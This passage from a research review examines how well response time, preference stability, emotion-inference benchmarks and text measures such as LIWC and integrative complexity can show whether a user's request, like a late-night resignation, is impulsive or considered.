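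Thinking longer seems to have made people apply the same strategy a little more accurately. This result counts against the idea that slow deciders think quite differently from fast ones, although a sample of 128 could have missed a modest shift in strategy.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how well time could separate the groups. Their average times differed by 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. If the times in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, the best single cut-off would sort about two people in three correctly, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. If speed marked impulsive requests equally well, a fast request would raise the probability that the request was impulsive from a base rate of 5% to just under 10%. This estimate is probably too high, because the cut-off uses each person's average time over 60 similar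 choices, and an assistant would have the time for only one request.

Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, argue that the time people choose to take over a decision mostly shows how torn they are, while time pressure imposed by an experimenter can change what they decide. A meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants found that pushing people towards intuition made them more cooperative in games where selfishness paid best. The evidence on time limits in particular is less clear, because many participants ignored them.

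This suggests that an assistant should pay more attention to a deadline than to typing speed. If the user writes that her manager wants an answer by 2 a.m., the pressure might be affecting her decision. Fast typing alone doesn't necessarily mean that she is under pressure.

### Asking the same question again

For an assistant, speed matters as an indirect sign of whether the user would stand by her request. Researchers can test that more directly by asking people the same question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did so with decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants chose between two fictional patients, described by details such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in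 every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

The researchers scored each person's response stability. Someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who chose by coin toss in all ten would average about 62%, so scores in the eighties are less impressive than they sound.

Answers were about 99% stable on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on controversial pairs people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time across the two studies. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Neither the patients nor what the participants knew about them had changed.

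In a next-day check, people would contradict themselves more often than they depart from their usual answer, because either of the two answers could be the unusual one. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, which was typical for the controversial pairs, would give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) if each answer were independent of the last.

Boerstler and colleagues checked whether people changed their answers because they were rushing. In the larger study, leaving out answers that took less than nine seconds did not raise stability over all six pairs, which was 93.1% with every answer included and 92.1% without the fast ones. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of eight seconds compared with six. Stability was lowest when the two patients were nearly equal on the priorities implied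 by the person's other choices. Some participants may not have minded which patient got the kidney, in which case switching between them would be consistent with their preferences.

The larger study also asked participants to confirm each choice, much as an assistant might ask "Are you sure?" A window showed which patient they were about to give the kidney to and offered two buttons, "Yes, continue" and "No, go back". Participants went back in under 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. They rarely saw their choice as a mistake seconds after making it, although they would often choose differently on another day.

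That result counts against asking the user one question before sending her resignation. The table in the previous section assumed that a question would stop four impulsive resignations in five. Even if going back had caught only unstable answers, it would have caught at most about one in seven of those on the controversial pairs. If a question stopped only one impulsive resignation in seven, asking would be the best response only when the probability that the resignation was impulsive was between 41% and 51%. The comparison is loose, because unstable answers aren't necessarily impulsive, and a participant judging a fortieth imaginary patient has little reason to stop and think. Prompts on real platforms, where people face the consequences, are a better guide, and field trials have tested several.

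Keswani and colleagues found the 6–20% rate of switching mentioned earlier in a larger version of this experiment. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Answers were less stable when more considerations conflicted.

Slower answers were again less stable, and difficulty did not fully account for it. The researchers scaled each person's response times from 0 (their quickest answer) to 1 (their slowest). Going from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for how close the two patients were and how many factors the person seemed to weigh. The researchers call the link modest. It is also only a correlation, so slow answers might come from difficulty that their measure missed, or from tiredness.

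Speed didn't indicate stability either. Among participants with unstable answers, one group of 153 also kept changing how much importance they gave each factor, while another group of 55 kept roughly the same priorities. The first group answered faster. So some people probably do answer hastily and erratically, but others waver slowly, and a rule based on speed would detect only the hasty ones.

Preferences about trivial things also drift, within a much shorter time. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that when people chose between the same two snacks twice in a session, they were less likely to repeat their choice the more trials came in between.

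### Training a classifier on changes of mind

The next-day survey suggested earlier could also supply training data for a classifier, with every reversal labelled "impulsive", but some reversals would be ordinary wavering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are impulsive and all 50 users change their minds. If 10% of the other 950 also waver, they add 95 reversals. About two thirds of the "impulsive" labels would then be wrong, and a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have a precision of 34%. Far fewer than 10% of users would waver on requests with an obvious answer, but few people would need protection from those requests.

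These labelling errors would do more harm than random ones because they would fall mostly on close calls. People tend to make close calls slowly and with second thoughts, so the classifier would learn to treat hesitation as a sign of impulsiveness. It might flag a user who had agonised for weeks over her resignation and miss one who had decided in a rage and felt no doubt.

Someone who is almost evenly torn doesn't fit either definition well. She has weighed the request, so it isn't impulsive in the ordinary sense, but calm reflection might lead her to either answer. It may be better to give such cases their own label.

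Asking more than once would reduce the noise. If a settled user has a 10% chance of reversing each time, the chance that she reverses in at least two of three follow-ups is about 3%. In the example, that would cut the false labels from 95 to about 27 and raise precision to 65%. However, users might not put up with three follow-ups about one email, and they would have more time to learn something new before each one.

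Repeating a question also doesn't rule out that the later answer is the less thoughtful one. Many of Keswani and colleagues' steadier participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or getting tired and making less effort. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show which explanation is right, and that people would have to give their reasons. An assistant that treats a user's later answer as the true one could therefore replace a carefully considered wish with an answer the user gave when tired.

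### From laboratory choices to chat

Nearly all of this evidence comes from forced choices between two options that the experimenter supplied, and nobody in these experiments composed a request of their own. People had three seconds to answer in the money experiment and ten in the dictator game. The kidneys and shares were imaginary, and the kidney studies used members of the public rather than doctors or patients. These two groups might waver less, or waver over different cases.

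Response times also cover less of the thinking in a chat than in a laboratory. In a laboratory, timing starts when the options appear, so the response time covers nearly all of the thinking. In a chat, a user may spend four seconds typing a message after three months of deliberation, and a five-minute pause could be a phone call. The laboratory results are therefore more useful as a reason to distrust pace than as a guide to interpreting it in conversation, where it may be an even weaker signal.

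*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test that is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. People compared pairs of AI replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called one reply "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

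Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be preferences that faded instead of reversing. Ten people are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and rating a reply matters much less than resigning. Even so, about a quarter of the strong preferences, which concerned people's own questions, failed to reappear after three days. An assistant would probably learn something by asking the user at 1:40 how strongly she feels, but even a strong preference might not last until the weekend.

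## How well models' readings match what people say they feel

Language models' readings of a writer's emotions are often plausible, but they match the writer's own account only loosely. In the test closest to ordinary use of an assistant, people recorded their feelings while chatting with a model. Eleven models later read those chats and identified between 16% and 25% of the recorded feelings, and human readers probably do only a little better. So if a user who is resigning seems angry, an assistant has to allow for the chance that she isn't before treating anger as evidence that her decision is impulsive.

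### Why most tests measure expressed emotion

To score a model's readings, researchers need texts labeled with emotions, and they usually pay people other than the writers to label them. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, compared 14 earlier emotion datasets. Crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts labeled 13 of them. The other is a 1990s survey in which people described times they had felt each of seven emotions that the survey's researchers had chosen. A model's score on the 13 therefore measures how well it agrees with readers about the emotion a text expresses, rather than how well it identifies what the writer felt.

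There are practical reasons for this. Many of the texts are tweets, film subtitles or news headlines, whose authors are hard to reach, and one dataset uses the Grimms' fairy tales. Readers are also cheaper. For *CAREBench*, a set of personal stories, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) paid £4.20 for each story labelled by its writer and £1.68 for each reading by someone else.

Labels from outside readers can look more trustworthy than they are, because readers tend to agree with one another. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, note that observers of recorded speech consistently agree with each other more than with the speaker. Even if five readers all agree that a user's message sounds angry, the user may not feel angry.

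Li and colleagues accept labels from outside readers for detecting toxic or hateful posts, where the effect on readers matters. They object to using such labels for an author's private state. A few recent studies have instead scored models against the writers' own reports.

### AttuneBench: feelings recorded during the conversation

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct of these studies. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chat models on randomly assigned topics such as debt, colleagues and breakups. Before and after each conversation, they rated their mood using the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard psychological questionnaire with ten positive words, such as "inspired", and ten negative words, such as "irritable". During the conversation, they could tag any turn with one or more of these words when their mood shifted or they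 felt something strongly. They reviewed the tags in the same session. The median conversation had six turns.

Eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the participant's tags turn by turn in each conversation, without seeing later turns. The main score, *F1*, combines precision (the share of the model's tags that the participant had also used) and recall (the share of the participant's tags that the model predicted).

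F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a participant tags a turn "upset" and "nervous", and the model predicts "upset", "jittery" and "hostile". One of the model's three tags is right, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the participant's two tags, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4.

This exact score gives the model no credit for predicting "jittery" when the participant chose "nervous". Lubrano and colleagues therefore added a partial-credit score, which maps each of the 20 words by how pleasant the feeling is and how calm or worked up the person is. The closer a wrong word is to the right one on this map, the more credit the model gets, so "jittery" for "nervous" would earn most of the credit and "hostile" much less.

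Ten of the eleven models had an exact F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and Qwen 2.5 72B had 0.106. With partial credit, the best result was 0.278, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' ratings of emotional intensity were off by an average of about 1.3 to 1.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The scores are low and close together. Mistral Large, from 2024, had an exact F1 of 0.137, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, had 0.141, although models improved greatly at most other tasks in those two years. This suggests that much of what the participants felt was not in the text. The benchmark dates from May 2026, so newer models may still do better.

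Some conversations were much harder to read than others:

| Conversations | Number | Average partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reported no mental health diagnosis | 107 | 0.310 |
| Participant reported a diagnosis | 93 | 0.202 |
| Mood improved | 71 | 0.287 |
| Mood stayed about the same | 78 | 0.256 |
| Mood worsened | 40 | 0.195 |

(In the other 11 conversations, positive and negative feelings both rose, and the average score was 0.345.)

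All eleven models did worse with participants who had a diagnosis, such as anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the 20 words are a worse fit for how these participants express emotion. But the group has only five people, and three of the study's eleven participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so one or two people with unusual tagging habits could account for much of the difference. The result justifies a larger study but doesn't yet support claims about people with anxiety in general.

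The result for worsening moods has the same weakness, but it is relevant to the user at 1:40 a.m. If her manager's message has just worsened her mood, she is in the group whose feelings models read least accurately.

Models were a little better with this group at a different task, predicting which of several replies the participant would prefer. They got 55.8% of comparisons right when the participant's mood worsened and about 53% otherwise (guessing would get 50%). Across all conversations, success at naming feelings was almost unrelated to success at predicting preferred replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting preferences (64.6%) but only average at naming feelings. So an assistant might choose a reply that suits the user without knowing what she feels, or recognize her anger and still respond in a way she dislikes.

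### Whether background information helps

Lubrano and colleagues tested whether models do better when given a profile of the participant, made up of mood ratings from before the conversation and questionnaire results on personality, wellbeing, depression, anxiety and sleep. For most models, the profiles did not improve the benchmark's overall score, of which emotion tracking makes up about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.7 may be a partial exception. Its exact F1 was 0.194 with the profiles, compared with 0.140 on the full benchmark, but it became worse at predicting how participants wanted the chat model to behave. The team tested the profiles on only 25 conversations per model, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

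Li and colleagues found much the same with simpler information. When they gave models the age, gender and race of a post's author, the readings improved by a statistically detectable amount, but too little to matter in practice.

Neither experiment tested the background information that would help most with a resignation, such as how freely the user swears or what she has written in anger before and later taken back. A depression score doesn't show these things. An assistant with a long account history might have some of this information, but these results don't show how much it would help.

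The short word list in *AttuneBench* also limits how accurately anyone could label a feeling. It has "hostile" and "upset" but not "angry", "sad", "relieved" or "calm". A participant who felt relieved had to choose the nearest word or leave the turn untagged. The list also includes both "scared" and "afraid", so a model that reads a participant correctly can still be marked wrong for choosing the other synonym, at least under exact scoring. The participants were all native English speakers in the United States and talked about assigned topics, sometimes describing old events as if they were happening now.

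### Why posts and stories are easier

In 2025, Li and colleagues studied social media posts and got higher scores with older models. The people who wrote the posts labelled their own, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2024 also labelled each post, and the researchers took the majority label from each group.

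| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

(Each figure is an average over all the emotions, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The models had a higher F1 than both groups of readers, but their whole advantage over similar readers came from recall. They named more of the emotions that authors had chosen, but their precision was no higher than those readers', with about 38% of the emotions they named being correct. An assistant that acts on a reading of anger needs high precision.

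We can't conclude from these figures that models have become worse since 2024, because the tasks are so different. In Li and colleagues' study, people labelled what their own posts expressed, which is easier for a reader to guess than what someone felt during one turn of a chat. People also write posts for an audience. In the posts that everyone read correctly, the writer usually stated the feeling outright, with words like "happy" or "thank you".

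Many of the posts that readers got badly wrong had little emotional wording. One author introduced a pet dove in two short sentences with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from the middle of a discussion that the reader couldn't see. In many cases the words sounded emotional but the author chose "neutral". This last pattern matters most for false alarms, because it means that people sometimes use strong wording without reporting any strong feeling.

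Scores rise further when people set out to describe their feelings. For *CAREBench*, a chatbot asked 1,000 people guided questions about a recent emotional event and assembled each person's answers into a story of about 95 words. The participants then labelled their own emotions. For 500 of the stories, the researchers also collected labels from five outside readers each. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the human readers. On positive emotions, the models scored 0.49 and 0.56, and the readers scored 0.62. The models often missed hope and gratitude in particular.

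So current models can read negative emotion fairly well in a text written to explain an emotional event. The user who writes "Send my manager my resignation, now" isn't explaining anything, and her message is closer to the turns in *AttuneBench* than to these stories. The assistant would have a better chance of reading her emotions if she first spent three paragraphs describing the evening.

*CAREBench* also tested whether considering the writer's point of view helps models. Sun and colleagues asked the writers to explain how they had judged the event, such as how much control they had and who was responsible. Models given those explanations predicted the writers' ratings of the event better, but they did not reliably predict the emotions better. When models had to invent the explanations, their readings of negative emotion mostly got worse, and GPT-5.2's F1 fell by 0.10. The researchers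 noticed that the invented explanations tended to be exaggerated. An assistant that reasons at length about why the user must be furious may therefore make a mistake that asking her could have prevented.

### A convincing reading can still be wrong

Shu and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, as in "I feel scared". They then hid the word and asked 14 models, all now old, to supply it. The hidden words covered 251 emotions. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples. Exact matching is a strict test with 251 options, so the researchers also compared the words on eight basic emotions plus positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o's word matched the writer's on all ten in 39% of cases, or 44% with examples.

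Giving GPT-4o whole posts, about 1,000 words longer than the extracts, did not change its accuracy. Asking the models to think step by step lowered accuracy on average, though GPT-4o's score barely changed.

Some of the errors were systematic. Models overused words such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where people had written "disheartened", "restless" or "annoyed". They also predicted milder feelings than people reported, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". An assistant that does this could underestimate the anger that might make a resignation impulsive.

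In a follow-up, three experts on emotion read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's belonged to different basic emotions. They picked the word that fitted better without knowing which was the writer's. A majority chose the model's word for 97 posts, chose the writer's for 89, and found both suitable for five. The experts split three ways on the other 22. All three agreed on only 36% of the posts.

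Experts slightly preferred the model's answer when it disagreed with the person who had the feeling. The experts may sometimes have been right, since a writer can pick a word carelessly. But the result means a company couldn't validate affect inference by having experts check whether the readings look reasonable, because many wrong readings would pass.

### Unhappiness is easier to read than agitation

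If outside readers misjudge writers, a model that learns from those readers will tend to learn their mistakes. Yeo and Jaidka, in *Understanding Annotator Perception* (2025), measured this effect using 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. The buyers had recorded their emotions, their judgments of the experience and whether they would recommend the product or buy it again. Two outsiders then rated each review on the same points. A model that used the outsiders' ratings to help predict buyers' intentions was 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than a comparable model that used the buyers' own ratings. For example, accuracy at predicting whether a buyer would recommend the purchase fell from 73% to 64%.

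Readers inferred what buyers intended to do more accurately than they inferred how buyers had judged most aspects of the experience. Their ratings of intentions correlated at 0.47 with the buyers' own. This is moderately encouraging because, for an assistant, predicting what a user will want later matters more than naming her feeling. Reviews are an easy case, though, because people write them to say whether a purchase was worth it.

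El-Tawil and colleagues found that how well a model's readings match people's own ratings also depends on which aspect of an emotion it tries to read. They separated *valence* (how pleasant a feeling is) from *activation* (how calm or excited the person is). Their main test used 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They measured agreement with a concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

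A model trained on outsiders' ratings of podcasts agreed fairly well with outsiders' ratings of activation in these monologues (0.48), but hardly at all with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). Models that read transcripts did little better on activation, but most reached an agreement of about 0.3 with the speakers on valence. Averaged over each monologue, the human observers' ratings also matched the speakers' better on valence (0.35) than on activation (slightly below zero).

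Valence was much easier to read when the subject mattered to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5. Agreement between its valence readings and the speakers' own was 0.8 for monologues it rated 5, 0.49 for those it rated 4, and near zero for those it rated 1 or 2. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain.

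Resigning is presumably significant to anyone who does it, so an assistant may be able to tell that the user is unhappy. But a user can be very unhappy with her job and have thought for months about leaving it. People use "the heat of the moment" to mean something closer to activation, which neither models nor listeners could recover.

*Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis* (Džubur and Pejović, 2025), a small study of phone use, also found no link between on-screen text and the activation people reported. Twelve people, mostly students, had an app called AV-Sense on their phones for two weeks. After five minutes of continuous phone use, the app asked them to mark their mood on a grid of valence and arousal (another word for activation) and saved the text that had been on their screens. It collected 787 mood reports and about 650,000 pieces of text.

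The researchers then had GPT-5-nano predict the moods from the text, using either a few of the person's earlier examples or written instructions. They compared it with a baseline that ignored the text and always guessed that person's average mood. Of the ten people with enough data, the baseline was at least as accurate as both versions of the model for seven on valence and for eight on arousal. The correlation between how positive the text was and how pleasant people felt was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The intensity of the text had no relationship with arousal.

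The text was mostly what people were reading on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. By default the app excluded messaging apps, where people write about themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about a user's own messages. It does count against the idea that a phone or a provider could learn what a conversation leaves out by tracking what else someone reads. The success of the simple guess also supports judging people against their own usual mood.

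### Whether self-reports are a fair standard

All these scores are valid only if people report their feelings correctly, and they often don't. Li and colleagues found labels that looked careless, but kept them because nobody could prove an author wrong about their own state. One AV-Sense participant marked the exact middle of the grid almost every time. In *AttuneBench*, one participant later served as a human reader and had to predict their own answers from a conversation they'd had weeks earlier. They matched their original preference between replies in only 60% of comparisons, and did not reproduce their rating of how well the chat model had met their needs. That is one person and one conversation, but it shows that such answers can be unstable.

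Random errors of this kind make every model look worse than it is. For a correlation, a standard formula estimates the size of the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Reliability is how strongly two reports of the same state by the same person would correlate. None of these studies measured it. If it were 0.7, correcting for errors in the self-reports would raise Yeo and Jaidka's figure for intentions from 0.47 to 0.56, and the AV-Sense figure from 0.14 to 0.17. If it were 0.5, they would rise to 0.66 and 0.20. This correction doesn't allow for errors in the readings. Noise in the self-reports could therefore hide a good part of a moderate relationship, but correcting for it can't make a very weak relationship strong.

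Systematic errors are harder to deal with. People may hide feelings that embarrass them, or fail to notice them. If someone typing in a fury insists she is calm, a reader who thinks she is angry may be right. The timing of the report also seems to matter. In El-Tawil and colleagues' second dataset, speakers acted out conversations and rated their own emotions later, while watching the recordings. Those ratings agreed far better with outsiders' ratings, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Acting probably explains some of this, since actors try to make emotions visible. But people watching recordings of themselves are also partly outside observers, so their ratings may have shifted from what they felt towards what they showed.

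Shu and colleagues defend self-reports because they remain the main way to study subjective feelings, and there is no better record. Psychologists also disagree about whether what people express reveals what they feel at all, and replacing self-reports with readers' labels would assume that it does.

An assistant needs to know whether the user would still want to resign after calm reflection, and neither record measures that directly. Anger that she shows but doesn't notice may or may not predict a change of mind better than anger that she reports. Researchers could test this by collecting both kinds of label and later asking people whether they stood by their requests, but none of these studies did.

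### What human performance implies

Human readers don't do well on these tests either. In the *AttuneBench* pilot, three people predicted participants' tags in seven conversations and had exact F1 scores of 0.168, 0.179 and 0.192. The best model scored lower, at 0.141, but that was across all 200 conversations, so the comparison is rough. The three readers also disagreed with each other, and on average two of them shared only 22.5% of their combined tags. Models did better than people on Li and colleagues' posts. On *CAREBench* the two were about level, with models ahead on negative emotions and people ahead on positive ones.

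When skilled readers and very different models all fail in the same way, the most likely explanation is that the text doesn't contain enough information. A more capable model might infer somewhat more from the text, but it can't detect a feeling that the words don't reflect at all. Human accuracy is therefore a poor standard for affect inference, because an assistant could match it and still be wrong about most of the feelings it names.

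The people in these comparisons were nearly all strangers to the writer. A friend would know how she sounds when she is joking, and whether she has threatened to quit before. Li and colleagues' readers did somewhat better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, so people who know the writer might do much better. Omar's line manager, who had seen him resign in anger and then carry on working, had that kind of knowledge. The studies show how well people can read a message from someone they don't know, which is also what an assistant with no memory of the user has to do.

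### No test of reflectiveness

These studies test how well models identify what someone feels, but none measures reflectiveness. As the four versions of the resignation request showed, a correct answer about feelings can leave open the more important question of how far the person has thought the request through. No study published in 2026 appears to score a model's judgment of that, either against the person's own account or against a later change of mind.

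The closest study is *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), which looks at how people think through big life decisions with a conversational agent. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) introduced the agent, which sorts a user's thoughts into three groups: feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. For each group, it adds the number of separate thoughts to the number of times the user has expanded on them. It treats a high total as a sign that the user has dwelt on that side of the decision too long, and normally steers the conversation towards the group with the lowest total.

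In the new study, the agent stopped at each of these points, told the user what pattern it had found, and asked why the pattern might exist and what to discuss next. Sixty-two people answered at 232 points. In 64 cases they said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most, which might indicate a considered decision. In 32 they named an emotion, such as guilt, or a need. In 16 they couldn't give a reason. The remaining answers included habits of thought and the nature of the decision.

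The same pattern could have very different explanations. In 19 cases, feelings led the other groups by a similar margin, so the cases looked alike to the agent and it would have treated them the same way. But users' answers in those cases fell into eight of the study's nine categories. Overall, the agent's planned next step matched what the user wanted in only 45% of cases.

Tarvirdians and colleagues did not try to separate impulsive decisions from considered ones, and they warn that people may have made up their reasons afterwards. One researcher did all the human coding, and when language models repeated it, their codes matched hers only moderately. Still, the study shows why counting the reasons in a message would be a poor measure of reflectiveness. Someone who talks only about feelings may be overwhelmed by them, or may have settled the practical questions long ago.

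The one hint of a usable signal was how much users had written about their decision before the agent joined in. Among the third who had written the most, 5% of explanations were emotional, compared with 17% among the third who had written the least. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It also comes from people who had sat down to write out their thoughts, so it may not apply to the user's eleven-word message at 1:40 a.m.

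## What phrasing and hour reveal in large text and usage records

Psychologists have measured something close to deliberation in written text for decades, and researchers using millions of messages have tracked how language changes over the day. Their findings describe groups much better than individuals. An assistant can use a message's wording to learn a little about the writer's general habits of thought, and its timing to learn a little about the sort of people who are awake at that hour. Neither is good evidence of whether a user who writes at 1:40 a.m. has decided to resign.

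### Counting small words

The simplest measures of deliberation count words. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists use widely, compares a text with lists of words for categories such as pronouns, anger or money. One of its summary scores, Analytical Thinking, depends on function words, the short words such as "the", "of" and "my" that hold sentences together. Before scaling, the score is roughly:

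raw score = articles + prepositions − pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text, and LIWC converts the result to a scale from 1 to 99. Articles and prepositions usually accompany nouns, so a description of things and how they relate scores high. Stories about people score low because they use many pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

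Researchers have used this index to approximate slow, deliberate thinking, as Markowitz notes in *Analytic thinking as revealed by function words* (2023). The evidence came from university admissions essays, where students who used more articles and prepositions, and fewer storytelling words such as pronouns, had higher grades at the end of college. But a student who has learned academic style would probably get good grades whether or not she deliberates more than others, so the result may have more to do with schooling.

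The program always gives the same text the same score. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, point out that gaining this kind of reliability can mean losing validity, which is how well a method measures what it is supposed to.

### Counting considerations

*Integrative complexity* is closer to what an assistant needs. It combines *differentiation*, or whether a text separates several considerations, with *integration*, or whether it relates them to one another. According to UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, the measure is based on the structure of someone's thoughts, not their content. A rater would therefore not assess whether the user's reasons for leaving were good. That suits the purpose here, because a considered request can still be unwise.

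*The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (Robertson, Aiello and Quercia, 2019) describes the seven-level scale that raters use. A text at level 1 takes a single view. At level 3 it states at least two views, and at level 5 it connects them in a new view. At level 7 it uses an overarching view to explain in detail how the alternatives relate. Levels 2 and 4 are for texts that only hint at the next level.

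Raters need several weeks of intensive training, so researchers have tried to automate the scoring. Robertson and colleagues trained a model on 639 hand-scored texts, including students' answers about religion and death and passages from the New Testament. They tested it on the 30 texts of the official test for human raters, which average 73 words. The model put 16 of them at the right level, compared with 13 for AutoIC, an older program that searches for telltale words and phrases. Neither program recognised any of the five texts above level 4.

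Matching the exact level is a demanding standard, and AutoIC's wrong scores were often close. Its scores correlate with expert raters' scores at about 0.5 for single paragraphs and 0.7 to 0.8 for whole documents, because errors in individual paragraphs partly cancel out over a longer text. Requests to an assistant are rarely longer than a paragraph, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

LIWC's analytic score is almost unrelated to expert ratings of integrative complexity, with a correlation of 0.14. Researchers have used both measures to study careful thinking, so an assistant's assessment of a user could depend on which one its developer picked.

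Language models seem to be much better than either program at recognising careful reasoning in text. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) tested several, including GPT-4, on 347 American and Canadian adults' accounts of a conflict at work. The task was to identify intellectual humility, open-mindedness, and attempts to see the other side and find a compromise. The models' answers matched those of expert coders more than 80% of the time, with a typical Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Newer models are probably at least as good.

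This is the most encouraging result for an assistant, and its subject is similar to a resignation. But the participants reflected at length on what had happened, as in the *CAREBench* stories, and a one-line request gives a model much less text to judge.

### Scoring the resignation request

The table applies both measures to the user's message and two alternatives. The word counts were done by hand, so LIWC's dictionary would give somewhat different figures. The complexity levels are estimates based on the scale's definitions.

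| Wording | Words | Raw analytic score | Integrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm done with these people. Send my manager my resignation, now." | 11 | −45 | 1 |
| "I've been thinking about this since March. I enjoy the work, but I can't keep working nights, and my partner agrees. Please send my manager my resignation." | 27 | −37 | 3 |
| "Please forward the attached notice of resignation to the manager of the department with immediate effect." | 16 | +44 | 1 |

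In the first message, "with" is the only word that raises the analytic score. Four pronouns ("I", "these" and "my" twice), one auxiliary verb (the "'m" in "I'm") and one adverb ("now") lower it. The total is −5 over 11 words, or −45%.

The second message contains far more evidence of thought, but its analytic score is only slightly higher, because people explain personal decisions with words like "I", "but" and "can't". The third is the first message tidied by an AI writing tool. It contains no more thought than the first, yet it scores about 80 points higher than the second. A detector that relied on this index would stop the user who had been thinking since March and let the tidied outburst through.

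Integrative complexity ranks these three messages sensibly, but it can't identify the user who signed with a new employer last week and types the first version tonight after her manager sends her an insulting message. Her message scores at level 1 because she left out her reasons. A score could also be misleadingly high if someone asked an AI writing tool for a letter that sounded balanced, since the tool can add an "on the other hand" that the user never considered.

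Word-count scores are very unstable in short texts. "Send my resignation" has a raw score of −33 and "Send the resignation" has +33, although nobody would infer anything from the difference. According to LIWC's guidance, its summary scores depend on having enough text. Length also affects integrative complexity, because it is hard to fit several considerations and their connections into a few words. Robertson and colleagues' model could distinguish online communities in longer posts, but detected little difference between them in posts of under about ten words.

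**Second-language writing** can lower the analytic score for reasons unrelated to thought. Russian, Polish and Chinese have no articles, and their native speakers sometimes leave articles out in English. Removing the three articles from the polished message lowers its score from 44 to 31. Education could raise the score, if people who write reports for a living use the same noun-heavy style for decisions they have barely considered.

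Strong feeling can also make writing more complex. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people's personal writing became more complex during severe distress, such as after a bereavement or a betrayal. When they applied their model to Reddit, posts on a depression forum averaged 2.06 on the seven-level scale, compared with 1.34 on a history forum and 1.44 on a science forum. The gap remained when they compared texts of similar length.

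That comparison isn't entirely fair, since many posts on the history and science forums are short questions, but it gives developers a reason not to treat complex wording as a sign of calm. Partisanship may have a similar effect. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) reports that Twitter accounts on the political left and right used a richer vocabulary than those in the centre, although the difference was not significant in its data on the COP26 climate summit or Ukraine. A user who has been arguing with her manager all evening might write an unusually elaborate message because she is involved in the dispute.

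### Predicting impatience from language

A stricter test than scoring the text itself is whether people's language predicts how impulsively they choose on a separate task. In *Temporal Horizons and Decision-Making*, Thorstad and Wolff (2016) collected people's tweets and converted expressions of future time into minutes, so "tomorrow" counted as 1,440 minutes ahead. They averaged these values to get each person's *temporal horizon*, or how far into the future that person tended to write about. The same people then made 60 choices between a smaller sum now and $100 after a delay of one week to 20 years.

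Among the 102 people in the analysis, those with longer horizons were more willing to wait, with a correlation of 0.204. This accounts for about 4% of the variation in willingness to wait. If both measures follow a bell curve, using someone's horizon to guess whether they are more or less patient than average would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.38.

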